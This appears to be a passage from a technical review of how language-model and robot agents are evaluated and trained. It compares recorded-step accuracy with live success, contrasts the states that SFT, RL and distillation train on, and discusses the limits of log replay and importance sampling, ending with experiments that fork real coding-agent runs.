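The closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. The human driver's recorded path, used as the plan, scored 94 when the other cars replayed their recorded motion but only 80 when they reacted to the tested car. Dauner and colleagues consider the replayed cars too aggressive, because they ignore the tested car, and the reacting cars too passive.

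In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) point out that a planner can often handle the standard closed-loop nuPlan scenarios, introduced by Dauner and colleagues, just by following its lane. They therefore also tested planners on interPlan, whose designers edited nuPlan scenes to create rare situations, such as having to cross several lanes to reach a goal. Many planners trained by imitation still did worse than PDM. A new rule-based planner that also proposes lane changes did much better on interPlan than all earlier ones.

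Distelzweig and colleagues also found that several planners drove no better overall when given perfect forecasts of what other road users would do. In one scenario, a planner using the perfect forecast caused a collision, but it avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast. A higher score on one component may therefore not improve the agent's overall performance, even when the score is reliable.

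### Similar step accuracy, different live success

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared many recent language models on open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the open-loop test, models answered 6,943 multiple-choice questions about 3,481 recorded agent steps, such as which action to take next or whether a proposed step is correct. In the closed-loop test, the same models acted in 127 environments, including web shopping, coding, games and robotics. At each step, the harness listed possible actions and carried out the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

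Nine models had step accuracies within four points of each other:

| Model | Step accuracy | Step questions unanswered | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 0.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.9% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| DiffusionGemma-26B-A4B | 68.2% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 68.1% | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
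| Jev | 67.8% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.4% | 0.7% | 18.9% |

Chen and colleagues highlight three models that tied at 67.8% on the step questions but whose live success ranged from 5.7% to 26.5%. The tie is partly a result of the scoring. Vega and Jev, which are built to return probabilities for a list of options without writing any text, got no credit for the 13% or so of step questions they didn't answer. They were probably more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B on the questions they did answer, and in the live environments they almost always answered.

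Qwen3.5-9B and the two Gemma models just above it in step accuracy make a fairer comparison, since all three answered every question. Their step accuracies are within 0.4 points of each other, but one succeeded in 5.7% of live runs, another in 13.0% and the third in 21.7%.

Training can also move the two scores in opposite directions. When Microsoft trained Qwen3.5-9B to produce Decision-1, step accuracy fell from 67.8% to 65.2%, but live success rose from 5.7% to 12.4%. Decision-1 left 13.7% of the questions blank, which may account for the drop in step accuracy. Even so, a developer who compared the two models only on step accuracy would have rejected the one that succeeded more often in live runs.

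Chen and colleagues suggest accumulating errors as one possible explanation for the gaps. The experiment cannot show how much these errors contribute, because the recorded steps and the live environments cover different tasks. The step questions come from seven tasks and leave out the benchmark's recorded game and robotics decisions, while the live environments include games and robotics. Judging whether someone else's step is correct is also a different skill from choosing one's own. In a few environments, such as driving, the world keeps moving while the model decides, which puts slow models at a disadvantage. A model could do badly live for any of these reasons even if its own errors never led it into unfamiliar states. To isolate the effect of those states, an evaluator would need recorded and live versions of the same tasks, with the same actions available in both.

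### The same models on recorded and live phone tasks

Yang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They tested 17 systems both on 398 recorded samples from AndroidControl and on AndroidWorld, a live benchmark in which the agent operates an Android device for up to 20 steps. The tasks are not identical, but in both the agent uses phone apps by tapping, typing and swiping.

The two scores agree fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the 17 systems, where 1 would mean the same order in both tests. All four models that Yang and colleagues trained improved on both. Their smallest model, for example, rose from 36.4% to 57.3% on the recorded steps and from 3.5% to 25.2% on the live tasks.

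The agreement breaks down among systems with similar open-loop scores:

| System | Recorded steps | Live tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-7B | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with UGround | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 32.2% |

With 398 samples, each open-loop score has a margin of error of about five points, so these six systems are effectively tied, yet their live success differs by up to 17 points. Rankings also reverse among systems whose open-loop scores are further apart. GPT-5-mini with UGround, a separate model that locates buttons, was 6.5 points behind GUI-Libra-7B on recorded steps (52.8%) but 11 points ahead on live tasks (40.9%).

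The GUI-Libra models may have an advantage on the recorded steps. Yang and colleagues trained them on phone recordings that included AndroidControl data, and even the reinforcement learning rewarded them for matching recorded actions. The models could therefore learn the habits of the people who made the recordings, whereas the GPT models would lose credit wherever they chose a different valid action. This explanation fits the scores, but others could too, such as a difference in how well the systems recover from mistakes.

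But familiarity with the recordings cannot explain every reversal. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which Yang and colleagues did not train, matched 44.9% of steps on recorded web tasks, while GPT-4o with UGround matched 36.2%. On live websites, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average success rate under two automated judges was 13.5%, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o.

### When recorded states are a good guide

*OpenCUA* points out that each live test needs a working environment, which takes a lot of computing power to set up and may change between evaluations. A live run also produces only one result, success or failure, while an open-loop test scores every step.

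Live results also vary widely between runs. With its decoding set to be as predictable as possible, one *OpenCUA* model completed 20.1% of live tasks in a single attempt but 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date. An open-loop test gives every model the same inputs each time, which removes this source of variation. It is also the right test for narrow questions, such as whether a model can find a particular button on a screen.

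*OpenCUA*'s open-loop benchmark, a set of 100 recorded Windows and macOS tasks, predicted live results fairly well. The live results came from OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 64.8% of recorded steps and completed 3.0% of live tasks, while OpenCUA-32B matched 79.1% and completed 29.7%. *OpenCUA* describes the relationship as a power law, in which live success is proportional to step accuracy raised to some power. The constant-error model would also produce a power law, because an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ and needs $n$ correct steps in a row succeeds with probability $p^n$. Small differences in step accuracy then become large differences in success, but the order of the models stays the same.

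Two features of this comparison probably made accuracy on recorded states a better predictor of live success. The benchmark accepts several actions per step, so it penalizes fewer valid alternatives. The 15-step limit also leaves little time to recover from a mistake, so differences in how well agents recover matter less.

Open-loop scores are most useful for ruling out weak models. In *System1-Arena*, no model with step accuracy below 63% succeeded in more than 6.6% of live runs. A developer with dozens of checkpoints could use recorded steps to discard the worst and save live runs for the rest, provided the checkpoints choose among valid actions in similar ways.

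*OpenCUA* reports two agents that scored similarly on recorded steps but differed in live runs when allowed more steps. OpenCUA-7B matched 75.2% of recorded steps, and OpenAI's computer-use agent matched 73.1%. With a limit of 15 steps, OpenAI's agent completed 26.0% of live tasks and OpenCUA-7B completed 24.3%, a difference within the range of OpenCUA-7B's three runs. With a limit of 100 steps, they completed 31.4% and 26.6%, a difference well outside that range. Training on other recordings from the same collection as the test probably raised OpenCUA-7B's step accuracy. OpenAI's agent was much better at recognizing when a task was finished, stopping at the right point in 80.0% of recordings compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B, but this had little effect on the average over all steps. The higher limit may also have given OpenAI's agent more opportunity to correct its mistakes, which the recorded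 steps could not measure.

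## How the training method decides which states a checkpoint can handle

SFT trains a model on states recorded from a demonstrator, while RL usually trains it on states from its own runs, including those that follow its mistakes. This difference can affect both which states a checkpoint reaches and how it acts in them.

### Whose states each method trains on

Suppose a demonstrator completes the kitchen task in seven commands. SFT turns each command into a training example. The input is the goal and everything that happened before that command in the demonstration, and training raises the probability that the model issues the same command. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training loss covers only the agent's own text, although the model also reads the environment's replies. If the model would have taken the raw beef to the cabinet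 at the fourth command, training makes this less likely. But the fifth example still starts with the agent at the microwave, so the model gets no example of retrieving the beef from a cabinet.

Multi-turn RL works differently:

1. The current model attempts a task several times, and the environment carries out its commands.
2. A program gives each run a reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
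3. The training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely.
4. The updated model produces the next set of runs.

If the model puts the beef in the cabinet in some of these runs, the kitchen with beef in the cabinet becomes a training state. A run in which the model gets the beef back and finishes the task earns a reward.

On-policy distillation combines features of both. A student model acts, and for each state it reaches, a teacher model provides either its probabilities for the next action or a short continuation. The student learns to imitate these outputs. This is close to DAgger, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

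Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, separates the source of the training states from the source of the training signal. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $d_\mu$ for the demonstrator's state distribution and $\tilde a(s)$ for the demonstrator's action. The three objectives are then:

| Method | States | Signal | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
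| SFT | Demonstrator's | Demonstrator's actions | Minimize $-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\mu}\left[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a(s)\mid s)\right]$ |
| Multi-turn RL | Current model's | Reward for the run | Maximize $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$ |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Teacher's answers | Minimize $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}}\left[D\left(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s),\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$ |

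Here $\tau$ is a complete run, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, and $D$ measures how far two probability distributions differ. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the RL objective is the model's expected success $J(\pi_\theta)$. The SFT objective averages over the same states and actions as the open-loop score $M$ and differs only in using the logarithm of the probability, so SFT almost directly trains a model for an open-loop test.

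### Why SFT and RL checkpoints diverge

Training changes a model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps. For RL with a reward for success, the direction of each step is the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi_\theta}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\left[A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right].$$

This is the performance difference lemma for a policy change small enough that the shift in visited states can be ignored. An RL update therefore favours actions that do better than the model's average in the states it currently reaches, and gives more weight to states the model reaches more often.

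Suppose the model takes the raw beef to the cabinet in 60% of its runs. Going to the microwave has a positive advantage, so reinforcement learning makes the model go to the cabinet less often, which changes the states it reaches. Taking the beef back out of the cabinet also has a positive advantage, so the model gets better at acting in that state too. SFT on the seven-command demonstration also trains the model to choose the microwave, but any improvement in what it does at the cabinet has to come from generalization.

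A model can also stop getting practice at recovering from a mistake during RL. As it stops going to the cabinet, fewer runs contain a recovery from there. An RL checkpoint could therefore be good at correcting the mistakes it made often during training but poor at correcting mistakes that only another checkpoint makes. Testing this would require having one checkpoint take over a run from the other.

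Common algorithms only approximate the advantage of each action. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model runs the same task several times, and every action in run $i$ gets the same advantage,

$$A^{(i)}=\frac{R^{(i)}-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If a run with a detour succeeds, the detour gets as much credit as the recovery. If all runs fail and the reward depends only on success, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The states that RL can use thus depend on the checkpoint it starts from.

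Zhang and colleagues found that two SFT checkpoints with similar scores can improve by different amounts under the same RL. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on 50,000 recorded runs of terminal tasks, one in the usual way and one that also learned to predict the terminal's replies. On the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the usual version succeeded in 4.5% of attempts and the other in 4.4%. After identical GRPO training, they succeeded in 5.6% and 7.2%, respectively. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the usual version stayed ahead on single attempts, but the other version solved more tasks when given 16 attempts at each.

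The version that had learned to predict replies also kept using a wider range of commands. Zhang and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. They measured it on the states each model visited, and then on one fixed set of recorded runs for all models. The difference appeared in both tests, so the models' visits to different states can't fully explain it.

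### A small test of the state-distribution view

Nie argues that SFT, RL and distillation affect a model differently largely because of differences in the states they train on. For any text a language model writes, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states averaged over the steps of a response.

The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nie also tested whether the model kept its performance on two unrelated question sets, TruthfulQA and MMLU. One SFT run used mild settings, while a "stress" run made five passes through the data at a high learning rate to provoke forgetting. The checkpoint from each run then served as a teacher for on-policy distillation, in which the teacher continued the text from points the student had reached. A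 separate run used RL with a reward for correct final answers.

| Run | Training states | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% | – |
| Mild SFT | Dataset | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% | 0.0096 |
| Stress SFT | Dataset | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | 0.0109 |
| Distillation from mild SFT | Student's own | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% | 0.0147 |
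| Distillation from stress SFT | Student's own | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% | 0.0109 |
| RL | Model's own | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% | 0.0110 |

The stress-SFT teacher's student beat it on all three tests. Nie suggests that some of the teacher's failures come from the states its own actions lead to. The student can avoid these failures because it uses the teacher's answers only in states that the student itself reaches.

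Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The student probably started from the base model, and if so, it may have moved only part of the way towards a bad teacher. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, its scores lie between those of the base model and the teacher. On GSM8K it beat both, but its lead over the base model was only 1.8 points. The reported runs do not include the student needed to isolate the effect of the states, one that learned from the same teacher for equally long but in the teacher's states.

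Other results fit the title poorly. Mild SFT used only dataset states, yet it scored four points higher than RL on GSM8K and forgot almost nothing. The training signal also made a large difference. With states still coming from the student, GSM8K accuracy fell to 4.0% when the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities instead of a continuation.

Nie had expected that a model would forget more if its states drifted further from the base model's. But the states drifted about equally far under stress SFT, distillation from the stress SFT model, and RL, while the models kept an average of 83%, 95% and 99% of their original scores on the two unrelated tests, respectively. Nie concludes that the source of the training states matters in ways that this distance does not measure. The distance may also be too crude, since it compares the words in the texts. The claim in the paper's abstract, that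 the source of the states can be as important as the form of the signal, is more cautious than the title. The experiments, which Nie describes as evidence for a hypothesis, are consistent with this claim but do not establish it. None of them involves an environment that responds to the model.

### Reinforcement learning on an expert's states

A training method's name does not determine which states it uses. A developer can apply SFT to a model's own successful runs, or RL to states that an expert recorded. *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used RL both on an expert's states and on the model's own.

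In Li and colleagues' task, an agent in a simulated home receives a picture and has to move until its own view matches it exactly. The agent can step 25 centimetres, turn, tilt its head or stop, with a limit of 30 actions in single-room tasks and 40 in multi-room tasks. The demonstrations came from a planning program that had access to the layout and the target position, and always took a shortest possible route. Li and colleagues used 1,600 of these demonstrations for SFT on Qwen3.5-9B.

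Single-turn RL training used expert demonstrations cut into separate steps. At each step, the model chose an action in a recorded state and got a reward of 1 if it matched the expert's action, or 0.1 if it chose a different action in the correct format. Its choice did not affect the next prompt. Although the algorithm was GRPO, it in effect trained the model for a higher open-loop score.

For multi-turn RL, the model acted in the live simulator, with eight runs per task. It earned rewards for getting closer to the target than before and for stopping in the right place, and lost points for each step and for stopping in the wrong place. The table shows success in 500 live episodes before and after each kind of RL:

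| Starting checkpoint | RL training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with written reasoning | Single-turn | 24.8% | 9.4% |
| SFT without reasoning | Single-turn | 44.2% | 26.2% |
| No SFT | Single-turn | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| SFT with past images in the history | Multi-turn | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| No SFT, past images in the history | Multi-turn | 0.0% | 26.2% |

The checkpoint that completed 9.4% of live episodes matched the expert's action in 72.1% of tests on recorded steps. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors that the model had not learned to recover from, because it had trained only on the expert's states.

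The size of the gap does not prove this by itself. An agent that chose correctly 72.1% of the time in every state, and never recovered from a mistake, would complete a seven-step task about 10% of the time. But most wrong moves in this task are easy to undo, and the limits leave time to do so. An agent that moved one action closer to the target 72.1% of the time, and one action further away otherwise, would need about 16 actions on average to complete a seven-action route.

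The reported rates of success and false stops imply that this checkpoint ran out of actions in about 88% of episodes. So it usually failed either to get back on course or to stop when it arrived, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the live episodes took place in homes that were not in the training data. Li and colleagues report no step accuracy for the SFT checkpoint, so it is unclear whether single-turn RL improved even step accuracy.

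Multi-turn RL added only 0.6 points to the best SFT checkpoint, or three more successes in 500 tasks, which could easily be chance. Success rose by 7.2 points in the easier multi-room tasks and fell by 4.8 points in the harder single-room ones, but each figure comes from only 125 tasks. The effect was much clearer on the model without SFT, whose success rate rose from zero to 26.2%.

Multi-turn and single-turn RL differed in their inputs, rewards and learning rates as well as their states. In multi-turn RL the model could refer back to earlier images, while in single-turn RL it had only a list of its recent actions. The learning rate for multi-turn RL from the SFT checkpoint was a tenth of that for single-turn RL. This could explain why multi-turn RL did no damage to that checkpoint, but a lower rate would hardly explain the large gain from the model without SFT.

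Training on an expert's states was still very effective in this study, where SFT alone reached a 50.8% success rate, almost twice that of multi-turn RL alone. RL on recorded steps is also not always harmful. Yang and colleagues' GUI-Libra models improved in live runs after SFT and RL that rewarded them for matching recorded actions. An evaluator comparing an SFT checkpoint with an RL checkpoint therefore needs to know where the RL states came from and what earned a reward.

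### Exploration and recovery in multi-turn RL agents

Even when RL trains a model on states it reaches itself, the reward influences which states those are. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that get stuck in loops, for example by repeating a command that has already failed. They added a penalty, one fortieth of the reward for success, for every step whose observation had already appeared in the episode. In ALFWorld, all failed commands get the same reply, so the penalty applies to every failed command in an episode after the first.

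To measure the effect, Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the same RL algorithm, settings and games, one with the penalty and one without. After 100 training steps, each agent played 128 episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones:

| Measure | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
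| Repeated observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Recovery after an impossible command | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

The penalty changed the training states before it had much effect on success. Around step 50, both agents completed about 21% of their training episodes, but the agent with the penalty encountered 21.6 different observations per episode, compared with 14.7 for the agent without it. By step 100, the agent with the penalty had encountered about 116,000 different combinations of game and observation, compared with 85,000 for the other. Dupty and colleagues trained each version only once, so another random seed might give somewhat different numbers.

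The agent with the penalty found the target object more often and seems to have done better after finding it. In new rooms, it completed about 61% of the episodes in which it had found the object, compared with 53% for the agent without the penalty. In familiar rooms, the shares were 66% and 51%. The agents did not continue from identical states, though, because they found the object in different episodes and with different numbers of actions left.

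In this study, an agent recovers if its next command after an impossible one is possible, whether or not that command helps. Putting raw beef in a cabinet is a mistake, but the command is possible, so this measure would not include the agent's attempt to correct the mistake.

A more fully trained agent with the penalty showed a less consistent advantage in recovery. Dupty and colleagues compared it with an agent they trained without the penalty using GiGPO, another multi-turn RL method. In familiar rooms, the agent with the penalty recovered after 92.5% of impossible commands and the GiGPO agent after 88.9%. In new rooms, the GiGPO agent recovered more often (78.1% compared with 64.6%) but completed fewer tasks (82.8% compared with 94.5%). The agents gave only about 73 and 50 impossible commands in the new rooms, so the difference in recovery could be chance. An agent can also complete more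 tasks despite weaker recovery if it makes fewer mistakes.

In the GiGPO agent's failed episodes in new rooms, 67% of observations were repeats. The figure was 25% for the agent with the penalty, which usually kept searching until it ran out of actions. These experiments show that two RL checkpoints can differ greatly in how well they explore and recover. They do not show that RL agents do either better than SFT agents, because no SFT checkpoint was included.

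### Better actions and better states in robot training

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, suggests that the choice of training states may matter less than the quality of the actions. It states that when robots learn from RL specialists, which are policies trained by RL for a single task, the improvements "stem mainly from action quality rather than state coverage".

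The claim comes from *RLDG* (Xu, Li et al., 2024), which trained RL specialists on precise tasks such as plugging in connectors, recorded their runs and used the recordings for SFT on general-purpose robot models. These models did better when trained on the recordings than on the same number of successful human demonstrations. In one assembly task, a model succeeded in all 20 trials when the data for the insertion phase came from a specialist, compared with 12 of 20 when humans demonstrated the whole task.

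To find out why, Xu and colleagues took human demonstrations of another insertion task and replaced each action with the one the specialist would have taken in the same state. With 25, 50 or 75 demonstrations, training on the relabeled data improved success by more than 50% over training on the original human data. Training on the specialist's own runs, which also changed the states, worked better still. They conclude that both actions and states contributed, but actions contributed more. The survey emphasizes the effect of the actions without mentioning that of the states.

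The experiment tested three of the four combinations of states and actions, omitting the specialist's states with human actions. As in the two-room example, the size of each contribution may depend on which change comes first, and these three combinations allow only one order. The experiment varied the states in the training data but did not measure which states the trained models reached.

Action quality probably matters more in precise insertion than in most tasks. Near the opening, the human demonstrators made small movements in many directions, while the specialist mostly moved straight towards it. A language agent chooses among distinct commands, so it may have less to gain from this kind of precision.

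A model trained on a specialist's successful actions can still fail, as *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) found. When an RL specialist took over during the critical phase of a robot task, every trial succeeded. A general model fine-tuned on ten of the specialist's runs succeeded in only 18 of 30 trials. It had copied the specialist's jitter, and some of its observations were outside the specialist's usual range, where the recordings may have contained few corrections. *Beyond Policy Patches* therefore recommends better action targets and training in states that the learner reaches. Ten runs may also have been too few, since Xu and colleagues needed 45 for a perfect score on one type of connector.

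Gao and colleagues also describe a direct comparison of SFT and RL on the robot model OpenVLA in simulation. RL generalized better when the test changed the task's meaning or the execution conditions, while the two methods did about equally well when only the appearance changed. This would fit with the RL model having learned to cope with unfamiliar situations during a run by practicing in states its own actions led to. But RL may also have taught it better actions in familiar states, and the success rates do not separate the two effects.

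## What happens when another model continues from a recorded state

Developers usually have logs of many earlier runs, and using one model's logs to estimate how well another would have done avoids expensive live runs. For agents, such estimates can be badly wrong, because the new model's first different command can lead to states that the logs do not contain. A more reliable method is to restore an intermediate state of a recorded run and let the new model continue live from there.

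### Log replay and its premise

Log replay uses the recorded runs of other models to estimate what a model would have achieved, without running it live. Developers use it to test routers, programs that choose which of several language models should handle a request. A router might send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. To test a router on single questions, a developer records every model's answer to every question once, then looks up the answer from whichever model the router picks. This works because the question is the same whichever model answers it.

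Newer routers can also switch models in the middle of an agent's run. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, points out that evaluators often test these routers in the same way, by substituting one model's recorded outputs into another model's run. This assumes that the rest of the run would have been the same. In the kitchen example, suppose an evaluator takes the log of the RL checkpoint's successful run and replaces its fourth command, "go to microwave", with the SFT checkpoint's "go to cabinet". In the log, the agent still heats the beef with its next command and finishes the task two commands later, which an agent standing at the cabinet could not have done.

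Some benchmarks use recorded data for speed and add a live test as a check. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests routers on 970 recorded points from agent runs and other tasks, and also tests them live on coding tasks.

### Correcting the logs with importance sampling

Statisticians have a standard correction for data that came from the wrong policy. Importance sampling gives more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often than the old one did, and less weight to runs that it would produce less often. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the logs and $\pi$ the policy under test. The weight of a run $\tau$ with $H$ actions, and the resulting estimate from $n$ logged runs, are

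$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The environment's own probabilities do not appear in the weight. They are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the evaluator does not need a model of the environment.

For example, the SFT checkpoint in the kitchen went to the microwave 40% of the time when it had the raw beef in hand, and then succeeded in 70% of those runs. An evaluator wants to know how often an agent would succeed if it always went to the microwave but otherwise acted like the SFT checkpoint. In 100 logged runs, the checkpoint should go to the microwave about 40 times and succeed in about 28 of them. Each of these 40 runs gets a weight of $1/0.4=2.5$, and the other 60 get a weight of zero. The estimate is $28\times2.5/100=70\%$,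 which is correct.

Only 40 of the 100 runs contributed to this estimate, although the two agents differ in just one decision. In a long run, they can differ at every step. If the new model picks the logged action 90% of the time, only about 0.5% of 50-step logs ($0.9^{50}$) match its choices throughout. When the new model always makes the same choice in a given state, any log with a mismatch gets a weight of zero, so about 50 of 10,000 logs would be usable.

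A model that chooses randomly may give every log some weight, but a few very large weights can still determine the result. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, for which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of logs when all weights are the same, and is close to 1 when a single log dominates. Suppose there are two possible actions at each of 50 steps. The old model chooses each half the time, while the new one chooses one 70% of the time and the other 30%. The effective sample size is then about one for every 1,700 logs, or about six for 10,000 logs.

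*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) called this problem the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the length of the task. It arises because the ratios at individual steps are multiplied together, which compounds their variation. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the basic estimator grows exponentially with the horizon.

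Two well-known methods shorten the product, but neither helps much with endpoint success for language agents. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the choices that came before it. When the only reward is for success at the end, that includes every choice, so the estimate does not change. Stationary importance sampling replaces the product with a single ratio of how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. Liu and colleagues show that this can reduce the growth in variance from exponential to quadratic. The reduction depends on different routes leading to the same state. This never happens for a language agent whose state includes its history, so the single ratio equals the original product.

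*TeamTR* (2026) trained a team of three language-model agents by updating them one after another. When it reweighted runs from before the updates, the effective sample size fell to 42% of the number of runs after one agent was updated and 18% after two were. Reusing an SFT checkpoint's runs to evaluate an RL checkpoint could be even harder, because RL usually involves many updates.

Lee (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, compared treatment policies based on language models with doctors' recorded decisions. With 500 patient records, the effective sample size was about two for both language-model policies, after extreme ratios at individual steps were capped. Capping is a common way to reduce variance, but it biases the estimate. The cap affected 89% of the ratios for one policy and 47% for the other.

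### Actions that are missing from the logs

Importance sampling also requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Otherwise, there are no runs to reweight for the missing actions, and collecting more logs from the same policy does not guarantee a correct estimate, as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out.

This coverage condition is hard to meet when actions are free text. A coding agent can list the files in a directory with many slightly different commands, and each counts as a separate action. Any reasoning it writes before the command also becomes part of the history. Even if the old model had a tiny chance of producing the new model's exact text, the logs would almost never contain it.

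Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that this already causes problems with single answers. They used Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 user prompts to estimate the quality of other models' answers. The effective sample size was 0.7% of the number of answers for a larger Llama model and 0.6% for Llama 3.3 70B with a different system prompt. Even for an identical copy, it was only 26%, when it should have been close to 100%. They suspect that the probabilities they computed for the logged answers did not match those the model had used, possibly because of differences in how the service ran the model.

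Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to over 80%, but the estimates still ordered only 47% of the pairs of models correctly, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. Smoothing prevents a few answers from dominating, but it cannot add answers that the old model never gave. For the three models that were not copies, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were of a kind typical of the new model. When the researchers instead let each model write new answers and scored them with a cheap automated judge, calibrated on a small set of better scores, they ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

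Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by asking a narrower question. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn of a conversation as a choice of tool and style, which leaves few enough options for the logs to cover. It evaluates individual turns, not whole conversations. Evaluators can also train a simulator on the logs and run the new model in it, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes. This method needs no weights, but its result depends on how well the simulator predicts what happens after commands that are rare or absent in the logs.

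### Forking a run

Gonuguntla measured what log replay misses by continuing real runs with a different model. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which an agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The two models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and each run had a limit of 50 steps. The procedure was as follows:

1. One model, the base model, works on a task until its run ends.
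2. The experimenter chooses two fork points, at 30% and 70% of the length of this run.
3. For each fork, the software starts a fresh copy of the environment and repeats all the base model's commands up to that point.
4. The model that continues receives the recorded history, so it has the same input that the base model had.
5. In a swap, the other model continues. In a same-model control, the base model continues again.

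In the control, the original model continues from the recorded state, which shows how much a continuation can differ from the original run even when the model stays the same. Comparing the new model's continuations with the controls therefore gives better evidence of the new model's effect than comparing them with the original run.

The restored environments seem to have been accurate. Only one of 11,702 repeated commands had a different return code, which indicates success or failure, than it did originally. Comparing return codes is a weaker check than comparing full outputs, which can differ even when the codes match. However, any remaining error would affect the controls as well as the swaps.

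Gonuguntla ran the experiment in both directions on three sets of 30 tasks, one with all levels of difficulty and two with easy tasks, of which one added a reminder about the step limit. To compare the continuations, Gonuguntla used edit distance, the number of commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. A value of 0 means that the sequences are identical, and 1 means that they are completely different. The difference column gives the average difference between swap and control on the same task, with its 95% confidence interval:

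| Model change | Fork | Control | Swap | Paired difference | Recorded states still valid after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 14B | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | +0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | 3.2% |
| 4B to 14B | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | +0.25 (0.19 to 0.32) | 34.4% |
| 14B to 4B | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | +0.66 (0.58 to 0.74) | 8.0% |
| 14B to 4B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | +0.45 (0.37 to 0.53) | 39.4% |

The last column is the share of the original run's remaining steps that came before the first different command. After an early swap, this share was 3% to 8%, so a replay evaluator would have scored at least 92% of the later decisions in states that the new model did not reach. The first command was different in about three quarters of early swaps, compared with 35% of early controls for the 4B model and 6% for the 14B model.

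Edit distance counts any difference in wording, even between two commands that list the same files, so it probably overstates how much the agents' work differed. But a small difference in wording can affect a language agent's later decisions, since the command remains in its history.

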